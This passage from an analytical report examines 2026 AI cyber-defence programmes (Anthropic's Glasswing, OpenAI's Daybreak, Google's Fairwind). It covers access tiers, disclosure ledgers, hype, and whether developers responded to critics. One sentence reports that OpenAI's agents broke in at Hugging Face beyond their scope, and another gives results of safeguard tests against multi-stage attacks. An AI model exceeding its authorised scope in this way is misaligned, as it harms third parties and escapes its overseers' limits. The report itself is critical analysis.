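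Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Glasswing in June, including security firms, open-source providers and the US government. In IT Brew's *Anthropic’s Glasswing spreads its wings*, Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, welcomed the expansion but said that operators of critical infrastructure find it very hard to patch their systems, and that nobody knew how much organisations with fewer resources would benefit. Access alone would not solve this, since a small hospital with full use of Mythos Preview but nobody to install patches would have a long list of flaws and be no safer. Ji also questioned whether Anthropic and OpenAI should be running such partnerships, since they would then set the terms and decide whom to invite.

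### OpenAI's approved defenders

OpenAI has presented its own programme as open to a wider range of defenders, and individuals as well as companies can apply. The company announced it in February in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), and it is now called Daybreak. Fouad Matin, a researcher at OpenAI, told reporters in April that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). But OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber first to a vetted group, so it also chose which defenders got early access.

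OpenAI has made some effort to reach poorer defenders. Its *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) offered $10 million in credits to teams with fewer resources, though Anthropic had promised its partners up to ten times as much. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported that in June the company began letting vetted security firms use its models to protect their customers. A hospital that can afford to hire such a firm can benefit without passing OpenAI's checks itself. Nonprofits, open-source maintainers and operators of critical infrastructure can also request a subsidy through OpenAI's form, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, but it doesn't guarantee them money or access.

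Defenders have complained most about refusals. Many were meeting high refusal rates from all the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). At OpenAI, individuals who pass an identity check get Daybreak Blue, while Daybreak Red requires a separate approval. OpenAI reported in August that, on its test of advanced requests such as building a chain of exploits, Blue access raised GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate only from 1.5% to 2.0%, while the model for Red users reached 95.0%. The test leaves out everyday defensive tasks, where Blue may help much more.

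OpenAI has also limited access to its best models' security skills to a smaller group. Shortly before Astra's release, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reported that the company planned to let only a limited set of testers use the model's full power. Blue users can get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but on GPT-6.2 Astra they face the same safeguards as everyone else. OpenAI says it is working to relax those safeguards for them.

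On 19 August some Blue users found that their access had disappeared. About a dozen of them described this in *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum. One had used the service for more than a month and another for a single day, and several had received no warning. OpenAI replied that a technical issue had affected "a limited set of users" and emailed them a way to verify their identity again. The new check failed for several of them. One user reported being rejected three times and then being unable to start another check. Another wrote that support staff had blamed the loss on the technical issue but said they could not restore the earlier approval or change the new result.

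The posts are anonymous and don't show how many people lost access or how many of them did security work, but OpenAI confirms the central facts. On its help site, OpenAI calls the episode "our error" and apologises for the disruption. It also writes that it corrected a technical issue in its verification process "and removed access" from the affected accounts, which makes the removal sound deliberate. OpenAI may have mistakenly approved these people without a proper check, in which case some of those who failed the second time may never have met the requirements. Or it may have cut off legitimate users by accident, and its new check then wrongly rejected them. Support staff do not explain individual decisions, so the users can't tell which happened.

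In August OpenAI allowed applicants no retries or appeals. Some may now get another attempt, but according to OpenAI its support staff still cannot overturn a decision. Individuals also need a paid plan and a physical security key, and people in some regions cannot join. Strict checks make sense for a model with fewer safeguards. But the benefit OpenAI claims depends on defenders building their work around the model, which would be unwise when they might lose it overnight and have nobody to appeal to.

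Nobody outside Google seems to have examined access to its Fairwind Program in similar detail. As described, the programme addresses part of Schneier and Lie's criticism by offering early access to healthcare providers.

### Shares, partners and publicity

Anthropic had a lot to gain from attention in 2026. On 19 November it completed the largest initial public offering in history, selling shares at $83 that opened at $111.50, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Investors briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion that day. A claim that a model is too dangerous to sell is good advertising for the company that built it, and can impress investors who haven't used the model.

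The launch partners had commercial interests too. Amazon, whose cloud division was a partner, is a major backer of Anthropic, according to the Winnipeg Free Press. Security companies among the partners, such as CrowdStrike, could tell customers that they had a model their competitors lacked. Anthropic's $100 million in usage credits also worked as a free trial, because a partner that builds its scanning around Mythos Preview is likely to keep paying for it. Praise from a partner is therefore weaker evidence than a list of the flaws the partner has fixed.

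Some journalists saw the decision to withhold the model as publicity. *The AI Mythos* (Naureckas, 2026), an article for the media watchdog FAIR, quotes Brian Phillips of The Ringer, who described calling a model "too dangerous to release" as a move the industry has made before. In the best-known case, OpenAI withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2 in February 2019 for fear of misuse, then released it nine months later.

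The obvious reply is that a company loses money by withholding a good product. *Against credulous AI hype*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who thought that releasing Mythos would probably push Anthropic's yearly revenue into the hundreds of billions of dollars. The essay objects that Wiblin had not considered that Anthropic might have been building hype for a model that wasn't ready. Neither argument is very convincing. AISI tested the model in April and saw it do things that no earlier model had done, so it was clearly working, though it may still have been too expensive to run for everybody. Anthropic also gave up much less than Wiblin supposed, because two months later it released Fable 5, which it pitched as a safer version of Mythos, so most of the sales were only postponed.

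### Testing the claims and repeating them

The New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman paused his writing on the war with Iran to tell readers about a "stunning advance" with profound geopolitical implications. Newport called the column alarming and looked up Anthropic's benchmark scores, while Tom's Hardware looked up how many reports people had reviewed by hand. Neither needed access to the model to look up the figures behind the announcement.

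Sceptical writers could be just as careless. In November, Poireault misreported percentages from the ledger, whereas DIGIT also consulted Anthropic's dashboard. Whether reporters had checked the original numbers was a better guide to their accuracy than their opinion of Anthropic.

Several commentators considered whether Anthropic's claims were hype and decided they were more than that. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, acknowledged that Anthropic might benefit if people thought its model far more powerful than any before it, but saw "plenty of substance" behind the company's caution. Henry Ajder, an adviser on generative AI, said he did not regard the launch as "security theatre" and that the claims appeared substantial. The same article, which the AI Now Institute excerpted, quoted Heidy Khlaaf, who disagreed. She said that withholding the model served Anthropic's "safety first" image because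 the company could present the lack of a public release as a public service.

Ajder and Khlaaf were judging claims that almost nobody outside Anthropic and its partners could yet check. AISI's results soon supported Ajder's view of the model's ability to attack. But they did not include the comparison with existing security tools that Khlaaf had asked for, so her doubts about the benefit to defenders were not resolved.

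Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* accepted that the cautious launch was justified, but on weaker grounds. It described Fable as so impressive in use that other models felt "small and dumb". That impression is reasonable to report in a review, but it is poor evidence of how well a model finds or exploits software flaws.

### How much should a motive count?

A developer's motive to exaggerate is a reason to discount its announcement and ask for evidence, but it does not show that the claim is wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader gives a claim a 30% chance of being true before the developer makes it. If the developer would make the claim 90% of the time when it was true and 10% of the time when it was false, hearing it should raise the reader's estimate to 79%. If commercial pressure meant that the developer would make the claim 60% of the time when it was false,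 the estimate should rise only to 39%. It should fall below 30% only if the developer is more likely to make the claim when it is false than when it is true.

A developer's commercial interest matters less once somebody with different interests has checked its claim. Anthropic's share price doesn't affect whether Mythos Preview finished AISI's range or whether Mozilla's engineers changed Firefox. Commercial interest matters more for the survey of Glasswing partners, because nobody outside has checked their answers and Anthropic published the total about six weeks before it sold its shares.

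Commercial interest can also favour reassurance. In June, during the industry's negotiations with the Trump administration, OpenAI stressed that GPT-5.6 Sol was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at carrying out attacks, according to the Winnipeg Free Press. A developer can profit from calling a model dangerous when it wants attention and from calling it mainly defensive when it wants permission to release it, so the profit motive doesn't help anyone decide which statement to believe.

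Many of the critics also have something to sell. Jones's *The Scariest Thing About Anthropic Is How Well they make Fear Resonate* accuses Anthropic of "heart-attack marketing", which means making a threat sound worse and worse before introducing the product. Jones is chief security officer at Ontinue, a security vendor, so he knows the technique well and competes for the same customers' attention. Even if he is right about Anthropic's tone, the flaws may still be real. AI Law Wiki points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's restrictions "fear-based marketing" before his own company restricted its security models in much the same way. This makes him look inconsistent, but he could still have been right about Anthropic.

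Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said that almost nobody in the industry saw a factual basis for the government's action against Fable. There is reason to be wary of his view, because he now works for Corridor, an AI security company, and he relied on an analysis of research by Amazon, Anthropic's backer. But others can test his claim that he found no risks in Fable that other public models, including Chinese ones, did not already pose. An evaluator could give all the models the same tasks and compare the results.

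AISLE and VulnCheck also have products to sell, but they have made their work easier to check than most. Outsiders can rerun AISLE's scanner, as clearbluejar did, and compare VulnCheck's figures with Anthropic's own, as KIberblick did. Nobody can check the partners' survey this way until Anthropic publishes the answers.

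## Have developers changed their practice after criticism?

Five weeks after Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck showed how little of Glasswing's work anyone could look up, Anthropic opened a public dashboard and began listing its findings. His count may have prompted this, but the timing alone doesn't prove it, because developers announce something new about their security programmes every few weeks and a change soon follows almost any criticism.

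A stricter test counts a change as a response to criticism only if it came after the criticism, it addresses the critic's point, the developer had not already promised it, and the developer gives the criticism as a reason. Companies seldom admit that criticism influenced them, so a change that meets only the first three conditions is best called a possible response. Critics may also have contributed to a change the developer had already promised, because they can make a company keep a promise sooner or more fully.

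### The 90-day report

When Anthropic launched Glasswing on 7 April, it promised to report publicly within 90 days, by 6 July, on what it had learned and on any fixes and improvements it could disclose.

Anthropic met the literal terms of its promise to report within 90 days by publishing an update on 22 May, halfway through that period. The update gave the number of flaws fixed so far, described the shortage of people to check and repair them, and mentioned some improvements among partners, such as Palo Alto Networks' latest release, which had over five times as many patches as usual.

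But Anthropic called this an initial update and said it would give much more detail once users had installed the patches. It is unclear whether a fuller report appeared by 6 July. In its August announcement about Glasswing, Anthropic looked back on the programme but did not mention one. The survey of partners covers April to July and would have suited such a report, but Anthropic announced the survey's total only on 6 October.

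In the launch post, Anthropic also promised practical recommendations, written with leading security organisations, that might cover disclosure, software updates and automated patching. It set no deadline. In the May update, Anthropic offered advice such as shortening the time between patches and requiring more than a password to log in, but wrote that this advice was "not new".

### The dashboard and the long wait

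Anthropic released the dashboard and the disclosure ledger with the May update, after Garrity's April count, and they addressed the problem he had found. But Anthropic had already promised to report on fixes, and it presented the dashboard as a way to show the steps in its disclosure process and track progress, without mentioning any critic. Garrity may have influenced the form of the disclosure even if he didn't cause it, because a dated public list goes well beyond the single report Anthropic had promised.

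Garrity's next criticism was that the ledger had not changed since its launch. On 9 June, he counted ten findings that had passed Anthropic's 90-day deadline without any public details, and 168 more that would reach it within a month. He wrote that those 30 days would be "the real test".

Anthropic seems to have missed its own deadline for disclosing some findings. In the notes to its dashboard, Anthropic (2026) mentions updates on 26 August, 2 October and 2 November. If the ledger did not change between May and 26 August, the last of the 168 findings were about seven weeks overdue by then. Some delays may have been legitimate, because Anthropic's policy allows 14 extra days when a maintainer is making progress, and longer in unusual cases. The policy is also hard to apply because, as Garrity pointed out, Anthropic promises details after 90 days or when a patch comes out, whichever is sooner,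 but says in another passage that it generally waits 45 days after a patch.

Anthropic has updated the dashboard about once a month since late August. This is the regular maintenance Garrity had asked for, but it also came late, because Anthropic had promised in May that the dashboard would track its progress over time.

Several of his smaller complaints no longer apply. In June, the ledger left out CVE-2026-4747, the FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had showcased at the launch, and gave no CVE number for a flaw in the publishing software Ghost. By November, Anthropic's dashboard listed both numbers. Omitting the Ghost number was serious because security teams use CVE numbers to check whether their software is affected, and Todd reports that attackers have exploited that flaw.

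His request for CVSS details has not been met. In November the ledger still gave each severity rating as a single word, such as "high", without the answers behind it. A few findings' titles include a CVSS score, but a score alone doesn't show why Claude and a maintainer disagreed.

### Correcting the count

In the November update, Anthropic lowered three of its totals: reports sent to maintainers, reports maintainers acknowledged, and reports sent without an outside check. It explained that many of its reported findings duplicated its other findings, and that it had stopped counting the duplicates and some findings it had withdrawn.

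VulnCheck criticised the growing number of duplicates a week later, too late to have caused the correction, and could count them only because Anthropic had labelled them. Garrity's suspicion in September that Anthropic had reviewed the ledger too lightly is a more plausible cause, but Anthropic says it found the duplicates itself.

Anthropic's correction for duplicate reports made the programme look smaller and its fix rate look higher. Anthropic was right to make it, because a maintainer can't fix the same bug twice. It did not have to lower the number of reports that had gone through its outside firms, which suggests that most of the duplicates reached maintainers through the channel with no outside check.

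Anthropic has also set rules for handling its mistakes. If it publishes the wrong advisory number, the number stays visible with a line through it, and a wrong patch date stays on the record as a correction. These rules would help anyone investigating the problem Garrity raised in June, when he noticed patches older than Anthropic's reports, but they don't show whether he prompted them.

### From fifty partners to open applications

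Anthropic changed one rule within six weeks of the launch. At first, it expected partners to share what they learned with one another. On 18 May it said it was revising its position so that partners could also warn others who might have similar vulnerabilities (Babu, 2026, *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*). In April, Bruce Schneier and David Lie had asked developers to share as much data as possible. The new rule partly meets their request, but they wanted the data to be public, and the rule only lets partners choose to share it.

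The June expansion fits their criticism better. They had objected that the first group was mostly big software makers and had too few people who knew industrial and medical systems. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new organisations from more than 15 countries, and said that some were from industries poorly represented in the first group, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic had always intended the programme to grow, but did not say in which direction at the launch.

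Anthropic also came unusually close to giving a reason. It wrote that Glasswing had started broad conversations in the software industry and with governments, and that these "have informed how we've expanded the program". Some of those conversations were presumably critical, but Anthropic named no critics, and it may have learned from its partners' experience rather than from criticism.

A week later, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described selective access as a new centre of power, in which AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. Anthropic's answer, if it was one, came on 6 October, when it merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which gives approved security workers fewer refusals. Organisations no longer need to be chosen as partners. They can apply for one of three tiers:

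| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, studying malware, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

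By the third condition, the tiers themselves were not a response to criticism, because Anthropic had mentioned an upcoming verification programme in a footnote on launch day. The programme began in mid-April, according to a newsletter by AppSec Santa (2026), and at first covered only weaker models. The important change was Anthropic's promise in June to include models like Mythos, which came after critics had objected to the small group of partners. Anthropic repeated the promise in August in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains the change by saying that defenders need the most powerful tools too, as the critics had said.

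The tiers address much of the complaint about access. Todd notes that regional hospitals and municipal utilities of any size can apply for Defense Access, as can open-source maintainers and individual researchers with a record of finding flaws. The lowest tier also seems to carry less risk than Schneier and Lie's opponents feared. In a test of multi-stage attacks, Anthropic's safeguards blocked 46 of 50 trials under Defense Access. They blocked none under Red Team Access, and the model completed 34 of the 50 attacks, as many as it did without safeguards.

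A lone researcher who studies infusion pumps can get Defense Access, but building an exploit to prove that a flaw is dangerous requires Red Team Access, for which individuals still cannot apply. A university could apply, but the evidence listed in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) suits testing firms, companies' own attack teams and governments better than a university laboratory. Schneier and Lie had also wanted somebody to fund researchers' access, but the programme requires a paid account.

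Anthropic still decides who gets access, and it can narrow or withdraw that access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It now publishes its criteria, and rejected applicants can try again after seven days. It reviews each applicant for Specialized Access together with the US government, so it no longer makes the most sensitive decisions alone. This addresses one of Schneier and Lie's objections, but they had wanted rules coordinated between countries.

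Competition could explain some of these changes just as well as criticism does, because a company that saw customers going to a rival would have opened its programme even if nobody had criticised it. OpenAI was taking applications from individuals and companies months before Anthropic did so for its strongest models. OpenAI also let security firms use its models to protect their customers in June, and Anthropic announced a similar plan in August.

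### Money for fixing

Critics also said Glasswing found far more flaws than anyone fixed. On 21 August Anthropic announced the Defender Advantage Fund, which offers $35 million in credits for patching open-source software, automating scans and repairs, and making projects resistant to whole classes of attack. TNW (2026) noted that the announcement came after its own report that patching could not keep up with Glasswing's findings.

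Anthropic had identified the same bottleneck in May. On 2 June it said it would steadily shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and deploying the patches. The fund looks more like a way of carrying out that plan than a response to TNW, although public complaints may have made the plan more urgent.

The new $35 million is in credits for using Claude, so whether it will raise the number of fixes depends on how much of the work a model can do. The $4 million that Anthropic gave to open-source organisations in April was cash, which can pay a maintainer for a week's work. Credits can pay for proposed patches, but they can't pay for the maintainer's time to check the reports behind them, as curl's experience shows. The fund will help most where the recipient organisations have their own staff to do this checking.

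### Sending maintainers more

Some maintainers told Anthropic in the spring that they were overloaded, and a few asked it to slow down. Others wanted everything the model had found, including unchecked findings. Anthropic's best-documented response was to the maintainers who wanted everything.

By 22 May Anthropic had sent 1,129 unchecked reports at maintainers' request. On 8 October it turned this practice into a service, OSS Scanner, which regularly scans the projects that sign up and sends the results straight to their maintainers. The results include a demonstration of each flaw, an explanation and suggested patches. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*, reports that the requests for unreviewed findings prompted Anthropic to create the service. Anthropic said it also did so because its human reviewers could not keep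 up.

OSS Scanner therefore meets all four conditions, if a request counts as criticism. The maintainers' requests came first, the service gives them what they wanted, Anthropic seems not to have promised it earlier, and Anthropic cites the requests as a reason for it. But the service does not help critics who complained about false alarms, because it removes the human check that was catching those false alarms. It is also open only to established, widely used projects, according to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*.

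Schneier and Lie had asked how often the model is wrong before people filter its findings. Anthropic has still not published that rate, but as a side effect of the service, projects that sign up can now measure it. Daniel Stenberg's count of the 45 reports to curl was the first detailed public result, though the model may have filtered its own findings before sending them.

Maintainers who asked for fewer reports have seen less change. Anthropic sent about 27 reports a day in the first two months or so, and about 21 a day from 22 May to 2 November by its corrected count. The later rate was above 30 if it includes the duplicates and withdrawn findings that maintainers also received. Anthropic may have slowed down for particular projects, since according to its notes it contacts maintainers based on the severity of the findings and how many reports they already have. In May it also formed a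 partnership with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project, to help maintainers process and sort their reports. But the overall rate did not clearly fall, and some maintainers have changed their own practices to cope. DIGIT reports that the volume led curl to change how it handles reports of low and medium severity.

Anthropic has also changed how it describes maintainers' consent. In May, it wrote that it sometimes sent unchecked reports "on maintainers' request". By November, it said on its dashboard that it discloses some vulnerabilities directly, without the usual check, and that this "also happens" when maintainers ask. The newer wording implies that some maintainers received unchecked reports they hadn't asked for. Anthropic could clarify this by publishing how many of the 3,225 reports maintainers had requested.

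### The Cyber Mission's admission

Anthropic launched OSS Scanner and announced the Cyber Mission, a long-term programme for open-source software and critical infrastructure, on the same day. In the Cyber Mission announcement, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its partners had found many vulnerabilities, "but we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

This concession is notable because six months earlier Anthropic had described the project as a step towards a "durable advantage" for defenders. It matches what Schneier, Garrity and others had been saying, that finding flaws doesn't necessarily make anyone safer. Anthropic didn't credit them, and it had already written in May that finding flaws was no longer the main difficulty, but in October it applied this to its own results for the first time. The admission is still hard to test because the dashboard counts reports and patches,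 neither of which measures risk.

The infrastructure part of the mission pairs Anthropic's models and on-site engineers with outside companies, including industrial-systems specialists such as Dragos, Nozomi Networks and Rockwell Automation. Schneier and Lie had argued in April that the project needed this kind of expertise. The on-site engineers could also help with a problem Jessica Ji of Georgetown University raised, that operators of critical infrastructure struggle to install patches even when they have them.

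According to Johnson, Anthropic has offered models and technical support to more than half of the US states, but the new programme begins with a small group of providers to learn what works. Anthropic acknowledged that infrastructure is hard to defend "in many ways that AI cannot fix". A new model will not replace a 30-year-old controller that cannot receive updates. If the pilot group publishes how many weaknesses it fixed and how many it had to leave in place, outsiders will have much better evidence than another count of weaknesses found would give them.

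### OpenAI's changes to approved access

OpenAI's clearest change followed complaints in August about lost access and failed identity checks. The company apologised for what it called its own error and said some people might get another attempt, which it had not allowed at first. This addressed one of the complaints, and OpenAI apparently had not promised it before. In apologising, OpenAI came close to giving the criticism as its reason. The change was narrow, though, and Anthropic's rejected applicants have a firmer right to try again.

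Whether OpenAI tightened access in the spring is less certain. AppSec Santa writes that on 30 April the company restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders, and quotes a TechCrunch headline mocking OpenAI for copying Anthropic after criticising it. But OpenAI had offered the model only to vetted groups when it introduced the model two weeks earlier, so it's not clear what changed on 30 April. If OpenAI did tighten its rules, it moved away from what critics of restricted access wanted.

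OpenAI drew harsher criticism after its agents broke in at Hugging Face. It may have been responding to that criticism when it acknowledged in October that such behaviour creates new risks, and when it trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the scope that researchers set. Such training directly addresses the cause of these accidents, but only outside tests could show how well it works.

OpenAI appears to have changed little in how it reports fix counts, and it seems not to have published a list supporting its April total of over 3,000 repairs. It has also faced much less pressure to publish one than Anthropic has, and a developer can avoid scrutiny and the need to respond to it by keeping its records private.

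### Google DeepMind

Outsiders have published hardly any criticism of Google DeepMind's claims that its models help defenders, so there is little basis for judging whether the company changes its practice in response. For instance, nobody seems to have complained publicly about the rules for joining the Fairwind Program.

Fairwind's priorities include healthcare providers and governments, five months after Schneier and Lie complained that Anthropic had left such organisations out. Google may have learned from the reaction to Glasswing, in which it was a partner. But Fairwind was a new programme in September, so its design is not evidence that Google changed an existing practice. Outsiders would find it hard to notice any changes to CodeMender's reporting because there is no public ledger to show them.

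### Criticisms and changes compared

| Criticism | What developers changed | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Few fixes, and counts that outsiders could not check | Anthropic: dashboard, ledger, monthly updates, $35 million in credits | Possible response, but Anthropic had promised to report on fixes and to support patching |
| Too many false alarms | Anthropic: published accuracy rates for checked findings, labelled duplicates | Partial. No rate for unfiltered findings |
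| No baseline | Anthropic: comparisons with older models and partners' earlier results | Partial. No measured comparison with fuzzers or static analysers |
| No evidence of net effect | Anthropic: admission that risk had not fallen enough. OpenAI: acknowledgement of risks from its own agents | Concessions, without a measurement |
| Access for too few defenders | Anthropic: June expansion, October tiers. OpenAI: another identity check for some users | Possible responses. Anthropic cites "conversations", OpenAI its own error |
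| No independent audit | Anthropic: government review of some applicants | Not a response. The review covers users, not results |

Anthropic addressed the baseline only in its May update, six weeks after Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute asked how Mythos Preview compared with existing security tools. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. That is the right kind of comparison, because the partners' earlier rates presumably reflected the tools they already used. But Anthropic didn't publish those rates, and for Cloudflare, its example, it gave only the number of bugs found with the model. A team given free credits and more attention from its managers would also find more bugs with almost any tool.

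The request for an independent audit has produced the least change. At the launch, Anthropic suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might be "the ideal home" for large security projects in the medium term. Schneier and Lie wanted somebody to check such projects, but this body would have run them. In October Anthropic set up the Cyber Mission as its own programme, and neither it nor the new tiers seems to include an outside audit of results. The six firms that confirm Anthropic's findings are the closest to auditors, but Anthropic hires them and chooses what they see.
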